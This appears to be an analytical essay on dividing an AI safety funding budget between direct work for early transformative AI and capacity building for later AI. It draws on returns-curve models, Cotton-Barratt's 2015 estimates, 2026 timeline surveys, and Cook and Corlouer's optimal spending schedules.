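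People saving for retirement face the same two effects when interest rates rise. Saving becomes more rewarding, but they need to save less to reach a given income.

So if γ is above 1, a high *G* is a reason to spend less on capacity building, because a small programme will already provide for the late scenario. As γ becomes very large, the funder aims for equal effort in both scenarios, regardless of their probabilities. With *G* = 4, that means putting 80% of the budget into direct work, which gives 0.8 units of effort in either scenario.

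It is hard to say whether γ is above or below 1 for AI safety. The chance of success can't exceed 100%, so returns must eventually diminish faster than they would under square-root or logarithmic growth. A γ above 1 therefore seems most plausible to someone who expects that many people will work on the problem and probably solve it, and less plausible to someone who expects the field to stay small relative to its task.

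### Projects with a minimum size

In all these cases the first dollar does some good, but some projects achieve nothing until they reach a minimum size. Suppose a research team needs $7 million to produce anything useful and a training programme needs $6 million. A funder with $10 million can pay for only one of them, and would get nothing from either by giving each $5 million, so all the money should go to one. If each would add equally to the chance of success in its own scenario, the funder should choose the one for the likelier scenario. With $13 million the funder could pay for both.

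*G* has a more limited role when the late scenario requires a fixed amount of effort *T*. The funder then needs to spend only *T*/*G* on capacity building to reach that amount, so faster growth may make both projects affordable. Growth that takes effort past *T* has no additional value.

Much the same happens without a sharp threshold if effort becomes more productive as it accumulates, for instance because researchers need colleagues to work with. Rao shows that if every extra unit adds more than the one before, the whole budget should go to one use, because merging two partial efforts always increases the total. Often returns increase at first and diminish later, giving an S-shaped curve. *Modelling Sex Ratio and Numbers for Translocation in Meta-Population Management*, which includes a model of dividing resources among individuals, finds that one individual should get the whole budget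 if it is no larger than the amount with the highest return per unit.

These results apply only when someone knows where the threshold is. *The one charity theorem*, a short essay about dividing donations, discusses Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site where a project gets its money only if pledges reach a target. A small donor doesn't know how much other people will pledge. To that donor, each dollar slightly raises the chance of reaching the target, so the returns are smooth even though the target is a sharp threshold.

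### Problems of unknown difficulty

The usual argument for logarithmic returns in research starts from the same observation. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt supposes that researchers solve a problem completely once they have spent a certain amount on it, and not at all before. If they knew that amount, the returns curve would be a single step. But for some problems, such as writing down a concrete description of human values, nobody knows the amount to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range should have more than about a 30% chance of containing the amount needed.

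As an illustration, suppose a safety problem might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold range is equally likely. If the probability is also spread evenly within each range on a logarithmic scale, the chance of solving the problem by the time researchers have spent *z* years on it is

$P(z) = \dfrac{\ln(z/10)}{\ln(100{,}000/10)}$

Each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points, whether from 100 researcher-years to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 points after the first hundred and 0.011 after the first thousand.

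Those are the chances as estimated before any work began. If researchers have already spent a thousand years without success, they can rule out the easier possibilities, and the chance that the next year solves the problem is 0.022%, twice the original estimate. The chance still falls as work continues, but somewhat more slowly than in the original estimate.

A research field contains many problems, and some will turn out to be easy. Cotton-Barratt argues in a companion essay that returns to work on a whole field should also be roughly logarithmic, both in expectation and in results achieved. The argument assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery outweighs the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each group of problems ten times harder than the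 last takes ten times as much work and brings the same total benefit.

Cotton-Barratt checked the logarithmic approximation with a simple model of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them at once. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. In the model, it fell by a factor of only about 1.4, because few problems were left and each got more attention. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. So the approximation was good in the middle of a field's development and worse near the end.

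Mathematics also provides some evidence for logarithmic returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* reports that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. Logarithmic returns would predict this pattern, because exponential growth in effort would produce only steady progress. But the pattern dates from before AI began to solve famous problems, and mathematics may not be much like AI safety.

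The argument's main weakness is that it assumes logarithmic returns. One commenter on the same post calls this "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption to drop once somebody knows how the problem is structured. When COVID emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Yet doubling the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal.

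Some safety work is like this. A plan to inspect every large data centre, for example, has predictable costs and achieves little with a tenth of the inspectors. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar exception for a problem that combines something of unknown difficulty with a long but predictable task. The total work required can't be less than the predictable part, so early spending can't finish the job.

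New fields are another doubtful case. A second commenter points out that a cause may be neglected because nobody has a way to work on it, and that it may have no organisations able to use the money. The commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation to fund. Direct research on the late scenario has this problem today, because nobody can test safeguards on a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

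Even if returns are logarithmic, *x* = *p* is correct only if people are equally uncertain about the two problems. The wider the range of possible difficulties, the less each doubling of effort adds. In the appendix to the 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt notes that if one problem's difficulty might lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude and the other's within three, doubling the effort on the first adds half as much as doubling it on the second. If the late problem is the one with the wider range and *p* is 0.5, direct work should get two-thirds of the budget instead of half.

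That correction is fairly small. Being wrong about the curve can matter much more, as the table with different values of γ shows. According to the same appendix, a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the paper's conclusions. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable starting point for a research question that no one has answered yet, but a poor guide to projects whose costs someone can estimate.

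### When other people are also spending

A sole funder with logarithmic returns should always split the budget, because the first dollar for an otherwise unfunded scenario is enormously valuable. But real funders add to what others spend. In Cotton-Barratt's models, the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is everything that anyone will spend on the problem before the solution is needed. This includes future spending, so *r* will usually be larger in the late scenario, and extra work for that scenario will be worth less. The urn of ideas leads to the same conclusion, because if transformative AI is a long way off, someone else will probably draw a good idea later if nobody draws it now.

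As an illustration, suppose *p* is 0.3 and other people are providing 10 units of effort for the soon scenario and 100 for the late one. Leave growth aside, so that a unit spent on either scenario adds one unit of effort there. A funder with budget *B* who puts *s* into the soon scenario should maximise

$0.3\ln(10+s) + 0.7\ln(100+B-s)$

The first unit for the soon scenario is worth 0.3/10, or 0.03. The first unit for the late scenario is worth 0.7/100, or 0.007. The soon scenario is less likely, but an extra unit there is worth more than four times as much because so few people are working on it. The funder should therefore fund the soon scenario until the next unit there is also worth only 0.007, which takes about 33 units. After that, the funder should divide further money so that total effort on the two scenarios, including other people's, stays in the ratio 30 to 70.

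| Funder's budget (illustration) | To the soon scenario | To the late scenario | Share to the soon scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 33 | 33 | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 41 | 19 | 68% |
| 200 | 83 | 117 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 323 | 677 | 32% |

Engineers solve the same problem when they divide a transmitter's power among several noisy channels, using a method called water-filling. *Parallel Gaussian Channels* (Xie) introduces it as a way of dividing a budget for Christmas presents. In *Water Filling in Communications* (Gowers, Al-Izzi and colleagues), each channel's value is the logarithm of the sum of a fixed amount and the power the engineer adds. For the funder, the fixed amount is other people's effort.

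The name comes from picturing the budget as water poured into a tank with an uneven floor. In the illustration, the floor is at a height of 33 (10 divided by 0.3) across 30% of the tank's width, and at 143 (100 divided by 0.7) across the rest. The first 33 units or so of water fill the deep part up to the level of the higher floor, and any more spreads across the whole tank. *How to use our talents based on Information Theory* (2010) applies the same result to a person's time. People with little time should give up the activities they are worst at, and how many depends on how much time they have.

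A small funder can do best by putting its whole budget into one scenario, even though the field as a whole should split its money. In the illustration, people are putting 9% of their effort into the soon scenario, when 30% would be best, so a funder with 5 units helps most by putting all of them there. If the same funder controlled all 115 units, it would give about 35 to the soon scenario and 80 to the late one. The advice to the small funder assumes that other people don't change their plans in response. If many small funders noticed the same shortage and each acted on it separately, they could easily put in too much.

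*The one charity theorem* notes that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance. If a budget is too small to change the value of the next dollar, its returns are nearly constant, so all of it should go to the best option. A funder who wants to do the most good on average but is unsure which option is best should still give the whole budget to one, chosen using the best estimate available.

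*G* has no effect on the best split for a sole funder with logarithmic returns, but it matters for a small funder because their returns are nearly constant. In the illustration, if each unit of capacity building yields four units of later effort and other people's 100 units stay the same, the first unit for the late scenario is worth 0.028 instead of 0.007, almost as much as the 0.03 for the soon scenario. The budget below which everything should go to the soon scenario then shrinks from 33 units to less than one. If *G* is above about 4.3, a small budget should go wholly to capacity building instead.

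The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* lists some reasons for giving to several charities anyway. A donor active in several places may learn more about each, and a donor who backs only one charity may become too discouraged to continue if it fails. The article also makes an exception for very large donors and very small charities, where the donation changes how valuable the next dollar is.

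The funder's $10 million is small relative to the field's total spending. Suppose returns are logarithmic and others are spending $150 million on each kind of work, roughly what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave in 2025. Adding $10 million to either would lower the value of the next dollar there by only about 6%. Splitting the budget would therefore be best only if the two kinds of work were already within about 6% of each other in value per dollar, and nobody can estimate them that precisely. If total spending is higher, the range is narrower.

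The funder should therefore probably put all the money into one kind of work, but not necessarily into one grant. A training course with a budget of $1 million can't use $10 million without wasting some of it, so a funder who chooses capacity building might support ten such courses and no research teams.

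## Comparing one more unit of work for AI soon and AI later

A funder putting the whole budget into one kind of work needs to know where the next dollar does more good. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper gives two models for estimating this. The direct-value model counts only what a unit of work achieves directly, and the growth model counts only the further work it leads to. He designed them to err in opposite directions and thought the truth was probably somewhere between them.

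He counted AI as coming "soon" if people would first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and "later" if that was 20 to 70 years away. Counted from 2015, the dividing line was 2035. He put it where he thought the best strategies diverged, and noted that anyone could move it without changing the structure of the models. He left out timelines longer than 70 years because present work would matter less in those cases.

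### What the work itself achieves

In the direct-value model, an extra unit of work is worth the probability that people will face the problem, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it. With logarithmic returns, that chance is inversely proportional to *r*, the total resources that the problem will receive. A factor *n* allows for nearsightedness by measuring how relevant a unit of work is today compared with one done when AI has nearly arrived. If *S* is the soon problem and *L* the later one, the value of a unit of work on each compares as follows:

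$\dfrac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \dfrac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \dfrac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \dfrac{r(L)}{r(S)}$

A result above 1 favours work on the soon problem. In 2015 nearly everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later, so the first ratio was well below 1. The other two ratios could outweigh it, since people see a near problem more clearly and a distant one will probably receive more work in total.

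Nobody knows *r* either, and Cotton-Barratt pointed out that we should average 1/*r* rather than *r*. Suppose the soon problem is equally likely to receive 10 researcher-years or 1,000. The average is 505, but an extra researcher-year is worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be about 20. Most of that value comes from the possibility that hardly anyone else will work on the problem.

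### The further work it leads to

The direct-value model ignores any effect an extra unit of work has on how much work other people do. Cotton-Barratt doubted that this was realistic, so he went to the other extreme in the growth model. It assumes that total work on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the work already done. If someone raises that total by 1%, it stays 1% higher until AI arrives.

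With logarithmic returns, being 1% ahead is worth the same whatever the total, so the arrival date drops out. What matters is how much work it takes to get 1% ahead, which is one researcher-year if people have already done 100 and ten if they have done 1,000. If *h* is all the work done so far,

$\dfrac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \dfrac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \dfrac{h(L)}{h(S)}$

Cotton-Barratt thought it unrealistic to assume that attention would attract so much more attention, or that growth would never level off. Both assumptions make later-focused work look better than it probably is.

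### The guesses and what follows from them

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. He got eight for the probability ratio, made after a discussion, and five for each of the others, made without one.

| Ratio | Median | Spread of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | From 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 |
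| Total resources, later to soon | 10 | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 |
| Past work, later to soon | 3 | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 |

Ignoring other outcomes, a probability ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance that AI comes soon and an 82% chance that it comes later. With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work for AI soon is worth about three times as much as one for AI later. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so an extra unit of work for AI later is worth about 1.5 times as much as one for AI soon.

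Replacing the median with one person's guess can reverse either answer. One respondent thought the later problem would receive only 1.4 times as many resources as the soon one. Using that guess lowers the direct-value result to 0.46, which makes later-focused work worth more than twice as much. In the growth model, two of the five guesses about past work are high enough to favour the soon problem, giving results of 1.4 and 2.2. If every input takes its most extreme value, the direct-value result can be as low as 0.12 or as high as 153, though perhaps nobody held all of those views at once.

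Averaging everyone's results wouldn't settle which problem to favour, because the answer depends on which value is divided by which. If the ratio of soon to later is equally likely to be 10 or one-tenth, its average is 5.05, which seems to favour the soon problem. The ratio of later to soon also averages 5.05, which seems to favour the later one. Cotton-Barratt noted that the expected value of each kind of work should be calculated first and the two divided afterwards.

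He concluded that neither problem seemed to deserve priority by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project for one scenario would often beat a typical project for the other. He also took the results as weak evidence that the field should do more for the soon scenario. The medians support both conclusions, but they come from a handful of guesses at one institute.

Cotton-Barratt thought better estimates might be easy to get, because hardly anyone had tried. According to Kumar, Cotton-Barratt later led a project to produce them, with a recommended grant of $119,670. One plan was to measure nearsightedness by checking how well people had predicted which responses to past challenges would be useful.

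### Later-focused work as a way to attract more work

The direct-value model compares direct work on each problem, and the growth model compares the growth that each kind of work produces. The funder has to choose between direct work for the soon scenario and capacity building for the late one, and neither model compares those two options.

Cotton-Barratt said that work on the late scenario is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, so people should design it with that in mind. A technical paper about an unknown future kind of AI may contain little that anyone can use in thirty years, but it could still do a great deal of good if it persuades several able students to enter the field. He was less sure how this work compares with direct work for the soon scenario.

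The parts of the two models can be put together to make that comparison. A unit of direct work for the soon scenario is worth *p*(*S*) *n*(*S*)/*r*(*S*). A unit of capacity building yields *G* units of later effort, and if those units are fully relevant they are worth *p*(*L*) *G*/*r*(*L*) in total. So

$\dfrac{\text{direct work, soon}}{\text{capacity building, late}} = \dfrac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \dfrac{r(L)}{r(S)} \times \dfrac{n(S)}{G}$

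With the 2015 medians for probability and resources, this comes to 2.2 × *n*(*S*)/*G*. Even if present work were as relevant as work done just before AI arrives (*n*(*S*) = 1), capacity building would be more valuable whenever *G* was above 2.2. For a funder with a *G* of 4, it would have been nearly twice as valuable.

This also helps explain why Cotton-Barratt preferred separate efforts to one compromise strategy. Work aimed at AI arriving soon can make narrow assumptions about the AI, whereas work aimed at AI arriving later should mainly be good at attracting people. A project that tries to do both may do neither very well.

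In the discussion under *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the post that announced the paper, he gave examples of soon-focused work. Researchers could study the architectures most likely to produce AI, design ways to contain it, or assemble good data on human values in case AI could learn them easily. He accepted that all of this work might look useless in hindsight. A reader doubted that anyone could distinguish soon-focused from later-focused research, which would make it hard for a funder to divide money between them. This is less of a problem for the funder's two applicants, because testing today's models is clearly different from running a doctoral programme. The doubt still applies to theoretical research that might be useful whether AI arrives soon or later.

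### How far the models can be trusted

Both models estimate the value of the next unit of work, and that value changes as people act on the estimates. With the median guesses, the soon problem will receive a tenth as many resources as the later one. In the direct-value model, the next unit is equally valuable on either problem once the soon problem's total reaches a third of the later one's (0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33). But Cotton-Barratt estimated only ratios, not actual amounts, so nobody can tell whether reaching a third would take $10 million or $10 billion, or what share of a particular budget should go to each problem.

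Cotton-Barratt also treated the two problems as independent. He called this unrealistic but didn't know which way it biased the answer. The reader who doubted the distinction suggested that research for the soon scenario could create an environment that produces more and better research for the later one. But Cotton-Barratt worried that if soon-focused work grew large and seemed to promise that AI was coming, the field might look silly when it didn't come, and then struggle to get attention for the later problem. He thought people could guard against this.

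The assumption of logarithmic returns matters more. If the value of the next unit falls as *r* to the power −γ, the resource ratio in the direct-value model must be raised to the power γ. In the growth model, the arrival date no longer cancels out, and the result must be multiplied by (*r*(*S*)/*r*(*L*)) to the power 1 − γ. The table keeps all of the 2015 medians and uses the same returns curve for both problems.

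| Curvature | Direct-value result | Growth result |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 (square-root returns) | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| γ = 1 (logarithmic returns) | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| γ = 2 | 33 | 6.6 |

With square-root returns, the soon problem loses all its advantage in the direct-value model, and the later problem is nearly five times as good in the growth model. With γ = 2, both models favour the soon problem by a wide margin. Someone unsure about the returns curve should therefore be about as unsure which problem to favour as someone who doesn't know which respondent to believe.

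### With probabilities from 2026

The probability ratio has changed more visibly than any other input. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* surveyed 59 people who were due to attend a summit on existential risk in February 2026. They gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The most distant year given was 2045. If the dividing line is again 20 years away, in 2046, each of them has a probability ratio of at least 1. But as one commenter pointed out, people who think such AI is very far away are less likely to become safety leaders.

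The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a broader panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming this happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Drawing straight lines between those dates and multiplying by the 80% chance gives about 33% before 2046 and 45% in the fifty years after, a ratio of about 0.7. In October 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was a 75% chance of a first general AI system by October 2036. That leaves at most 25% for later dates, a ratio of at least 3.

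As an illustration, the next table combines these ratios with the 2015 medians for everything else. The last row moves the dividing line to five years, which is closer to the funder's "soon" scenario. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years.

| Source of the probability ratio | Dividing line | Ratio | Direct-value result | Growth result |
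|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt, 2015 median | 20 years | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 20 years | 0.7 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | 20 years | At least 1 | At least 15 | At least 3 |
| Metaculus | 20 years | At least 3 | At least 45 | At least 9 |
| Ord, in Forethought | 5 years | About 0.25 | 3.8 | 0.75 |

With a 20-year line, both models now favour the soon problem. The growth model does so for anyone who gives it more than a 25% chance. With a five-year line, Ord's forecast leads back almost exactly to the results of 2015. (A new line would also call for new guesses about resources and relevance, since five years leave much less time for work than twenty.)

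Past work has probably changed a lot as well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. A comment on the analysis quotes its estimate that technical safety staff have grown by 21% a year. At that steady rate, about 60% of all technical work would date from the last five years, when researchers could study large language models directly. Much of that recent work should be most useful if AI comes soon. If the soon problem has now received twice as much past work as the later one, the past-work ratio is 0.5 instead of 3. A funder with a probability ratio of 1 would then get a growth result of 0.5, which favours the later problem again.

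Total resources have probably shifted the same way. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt expected people to avoid work that assumes AI will come soon, for fear of looking foolish. Even if they are right to give early AI a 1% chance, they will seem to have wasted years of work 99 times out of 100. Ord thinks people in the field now hedge strongly towards early AI and may even be betting on it. He still expects safety work to be less neglected in future than today, so the problem should receive more resources in total if AI comes later, but perhaps not ten times more.

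The relevance of present work is harder to judge. Research on today's models is surely more relevant to AI that arrives in 2028 than any work from 2015 could have been. But if "soon" means within 20 years, it also includes 2035. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote, and he expects the core technologies to have changed a good deal by 2035.

These changes can reverse the funder's choice between direct work and capacity building. With a probability ratio of 1 and the old resource ratio of 10, fully relevant direct work for the soon scenario is worth 10/*G* times as much as capacity building for the late one. If *G* is 4, direct work is worth 2.5 times as much. If the resource ratio has fallen to 3, direct work is worth 3/*G* times as much, and at the same *G* capacity building is worth a third more than direct work.

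## When to build capacity and when to spend it

A funder who must commit $10 million today has to choose between direct work and capacity building, but one who can spread the spending over years can also save most of the money, let it grow, and pay for more direct work as transformative AI gets closer. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, though, and money saved for too long may never do any good.

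*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents two models of this problem. Both treat everyone who funds AI safety as one funder with one plan. The user supplies a timeline for AGI, and the model calculates how much to spend each year using optimal control theory, a method for finding the best path over time.

### A model of money

In the main model, the funder can spend money on research or influence, and unspent money grows. Research means technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence means control over how other people develop AI, through personal connections or laws. Together they make up "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra preparedness helps most in the middle of the curve. The funder wants to maximise the chance of success, averaged over the possible dates of AGI's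 arrival.

Without influence and various refinements, the model comes down to three equations:

$\dot M = rM - x, \qquad \dot R = x^{\eta}, \qquad U = \displaystyle\int_0^\infty f(t)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-l\,(R(t)-R_0)}}\,dt$

Here *M* is the funder's money, *r* is its growth rate, *x* is the amount spent per year, *R* is the stock of research, and *f*(*t*) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time *t*. *R*₀ is the stock of research at which success has a 50% chance, and *l* is the steepness of the S-shaped curve relating research to the chance of success.

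The exponent η determines how quickly returns diminish within a year. Cook and Corlouer set it at 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's budget produces only 23% more research. This makes rushing very inefficient: spending $10 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as spending $100 million in a single year. The low exponent also means that the best plan spends something every year, whatever timeline is entered, because the first dollars of any year are so productive.

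The best schedule follows a simple rule if the chance of success rises in a straight line with research, as it roughly does in the middle of the S. If *h*(*t*) is the hazard rate, spending should change at the proportional rate

$\dfrac{\dot x}{x} = \dfrac{r-h(t)}{1-\eta}$

A dollar held back for a year earns a return *r*, but there is a chance *h* that AGI arrives before anyone can use it. Spending should therefore rise over time if *r* is greater than *h*, and fall if it is less.

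Suppose half of the probability of AGI arriving falls evenly over the next five years and the other half over years 25 to 35. The hazard rate averages about 14% a year for the first five years, then is zero for twenty years. If money grows at 8.5% a year, the funder should start by spending about 5% of its capital a year and cut that spending by about a third over the first five years. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, spending should grow by about 13% a year until the late period begins. If money grows at 20% a year, the funder should start at about 2%, and spending should rise even during the first five years.

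Cook and Corlouer assumed that growth would begin at 20% and settle at 8.5%. In their full model, faster growth is a reason to spend a larger share now, the opposite of what happens in the illustration. This is probably because of the S-curve. A funder whose money grows quickly can expect to get near the top of the curve eventually, where extra dollars do little, so it can spend more early. The same two opposing effects make a high growth multiple favour capacity building under some returns curves and direct work under others.

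### How much to spend each year

Cook and Corlouer ran the full model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrived immediately, the chance of success would be 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The S-curve is flatter in harder cases. The table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

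| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

(These are rounded, and the write-up isn't entirely consistent. It gives the lowest rate as about 5% in one passage and 6.5% in another.)

They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, below every figure in the table. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the plan's value by 39% with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but by less than 2% with a 2050 median in the hard case.

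If safety is harder, the best spending rate is higher under the earliest median AGI timeline and lower under the other two. When safety is hard and AGI is decades away, early spending barely raises the chance of success, so it is better to let the money grow until it can buy enough preparedness to make a difference. If AGI is only eight years away, there is no time for this, so the funder has to spend quickly to improve the chance of success.

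A larger starting fund, a higher discount rate (which allows for other catastrophes that might make the work irrelevant) and returns that diminish more slowly also raise the spending rate. Spending sooner also makes sense if research becomes more expensive as it accumulates, because progress depends on a few people solving a few problems in order. Cook and Corlouer hadn't expected this result, though it fits with Ord's argument that work with many successive stages should start early.

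The rates don't show how to divide a budget between direct work and capacity building. Saved money is capacity, but the model's research spending covers both safety experiments and training for new researchers. The second model is closer to the choice the funder faces.

### A model of people, skills and trust

The alternate model has one stock of things that grow, *K*, and one of things that lose value, *C*. The first includes people, skills, trust, money and some kinds of knowledge. The second is direct work, such as putting safety ideas into practice on current systems or calling in favours from AI developers and policymakers. Cook and Corlouer call turning the first into the second "crunching". If *x* is the rate of crunching,

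$\dot K = rK - x, \qquad \dot C = c(t)\,x^{\eta} - \lambda C$

where *c*(*t*) falls over time as more people compete for influence. The chance of success is again S-shaped, but now it depends on *C* alone. Capacity that nobody has crunched by the time AGI arrives is wasted.

Direct work loses value quickly in this model. With λ at 0.5 a year, 61% of it is still useful after one year and 37% after two. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. The 40% rate matches the growth in full-time workers that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated for 2022 to 2025, though it looks high. The long-run rate is harder to believe, because at 20% a year capacity would become 95 times as large in 25 years.

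In the model, growth is so fast that the best strategy is to do very little direct work until AGI is close. The community should spend 5–10% of its capacity on direct work each year if the median forecast for AGI is 2030, and up to about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050.

For every timeline tested, crunching peaks after the most likely year for AGI. This is because around that year, the probability of arrival hardly changes from one year to the next, while capacity is still growing fast. Waiting another year therefore allows much more work with almost no drop in probability. The peak comes when the probability is falling about as fast as capacity grows.

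A funder considering only two possible dates can get a rough answer from the formula for a one-off split. If success rises linearly with direct work, an η of 0.3 corresponds to a curvature γ of 0.7. With equal weight on the two dates, direct work for the earlier one should get 36% of the capacity if the growth multiple *G* is 4, and still 12% if *G* is 100.

Cook and Corlouer warned that their results depend on the probability of AGI in the next few years. They fitted a log-normal curve, which starts at zero and gives little probability to the years just ahead. Anyone who thinks AGI has a substantial chance of arriving in those years should start spending faster than the model suggests.

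### When to bet on one date

People sometimes plan for a date they think is less likely, because they expect their work to make more difference if that date is right. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager, and in their main model it is the better choice under some conditions.

A wager on long timelines means saving even though AGI will probably come soon. This makes sense if success is very unlikely now but would become much more likely at a level of preparedness that the funder could reach in a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either not become much more expensive or not matter much. In one example, the median date for AGI is 2030 and the chance of success is just 0.1% if AGI arrives immediately. Spending everything now would leave the funder on the flat bottom of the S-curve, so it is better to save for the less likely case in which there's time to reach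 the steep part. In most of the model runs, however, a funder who expected AGI soon did best by spending soon.

A wager on short timelines means spending fast even though AGI will probably come late. It makes sense if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is either short-lived or quickly becoming more expensive. In the example, the median date for AGI is 2050. Cook and Corlouer thought that influence lost half its value about every 2.8 years, and that a dollar in 2022 bought only 60% as much influence as in 2015. They expected it eventually to buy only 2% as much. At prices like these, a funder who needs influence should buy it early, whatever the date of AGI. Cook and Corlouer recommended more study of this wager because it is available only now, whereas a funder who saves can still change course.

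*We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar argument about money for AI policy. It says that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because the Trump administration was still forming its position on AI and candidates who care about AI safety were running for office. That may well be true, but it is a reason to spend early on politics in particular, and not on things like doctoral programmes, which do not become more expensive because of an election.

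### A late warning

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder might get a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that it is coming. The funder then knows exactly how long is left and can spend part of its remaining money on last-minute work. They guessed that the warning would last about half a year, which was their estimate of the lead a cautious company might have over a less cautious one if it built AGI and held it back for safety reasons.

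A six-month warning in which the funder could spend 10% of its money raised the value of the plan by 36%, and a one-year warning in which it could spend 20% raised it by 56%. The best plan in the model also spent more before the warning came, even though a warning makes saved money less likely to arrive too late. Cook and Corlouer speculated that a warning works somewhat like starting with more money.

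These figures are unreliable because the economist Philip Trammell found an error in how the model handles the alarm. The model represents poorer returns after the alarm by raising spending to a smaller power, but the effect depends on the unit of money. If the funder spends $400 million and the unit is millions, 400^0.3 is 6.0 and 400^0.05 is 1.3, so the smaller power gives less research, as intended. If the unit is billions, 0.4^0.3 is 0.76 and 0.4^0.05 is 0.96, so the smaller power gives more. Cook pointed out that they had worked in millions and that their main results assumed no alarm, but also called the method "subtly problematic" and hadn't recalculated the results with a corrected one.

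The alarm matters more if AI can do safety research by the time it sounds. Cook and Corlouer assumed that money would buy hardly any extra research in the final months, because only a few people inside one company would have the necessary access. Cook later wrote that returns on spending could be higher after the alarm than before it, if automated science comes just before AGI and people can see it coming. In that case, the spending rate in the main results would be too fast, and a funder should keep more money in reserve.

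A warning would help most in the late scenario, where a funder might otherwise have to guess which of several decades to prepare for. In the soon scenario, a funder may already be receiving one. METR's finding that AI has sped up work at one leading company may be such a warning, but people disagree about what it means. That disagreement shows that a real warning is much less clear than the one in the model, which gives an exact date and is never false.

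### Planning with two views of the date

Two months after the first paper, Cook (2022) tested a divided belief directly in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. He imagined a funder who was unsure whether to believe a short timeline, with a median of 2027, or the Metaculus community's timeline, with a median of 2039. A footnote gives an example that closely resembles the soon and late scenarios, in which one view is that "scale is all you need to AGI" and the other is that AGI needs more difficult insights.

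| Weight on the short view | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

Cook found the best plan for each view, then calculated how well each plan would do if the other view were right. The next table gives the results for medium difficulty. Each value is the chance of success, discounted for other catastrophes.

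| Model | Plan made for | Value if the short view is right | Value if the Metaculus view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Short view | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Money | Metaculus view | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| Capacity | Short view | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Capacity | Metaculus view | 0.113 | 0.217 |

Someone who is wrongly certain of the short view does worst. Correcting that mistake raises the value of the plan by 35% in the money model and by about 45% in the capacity model. The loss is especially large in the capacity model because capacity grows so fast that spending it early gives up a great deal of later work. Correcting a mistaken certainty in the Metaculus view raises the plan's value by about 20% in either model. The summary at the top of the post reverses the two effects, giving 40% for a change of mind towards short timelines and 20% for a change away from them.

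A funder that gives the two views equal weight and can choose only between these plans should choose the Metaculus plan in both models, though its advantage in the money model is small. The Metaculus plan has an average value of 0.175 in the money model, compared with 0.170 for the short plan. In the capacity model, the averages are 0.165 and 0.141. The short plan is better if the weight on the short view is above 56% in the money model or above 77% in the capacity model.

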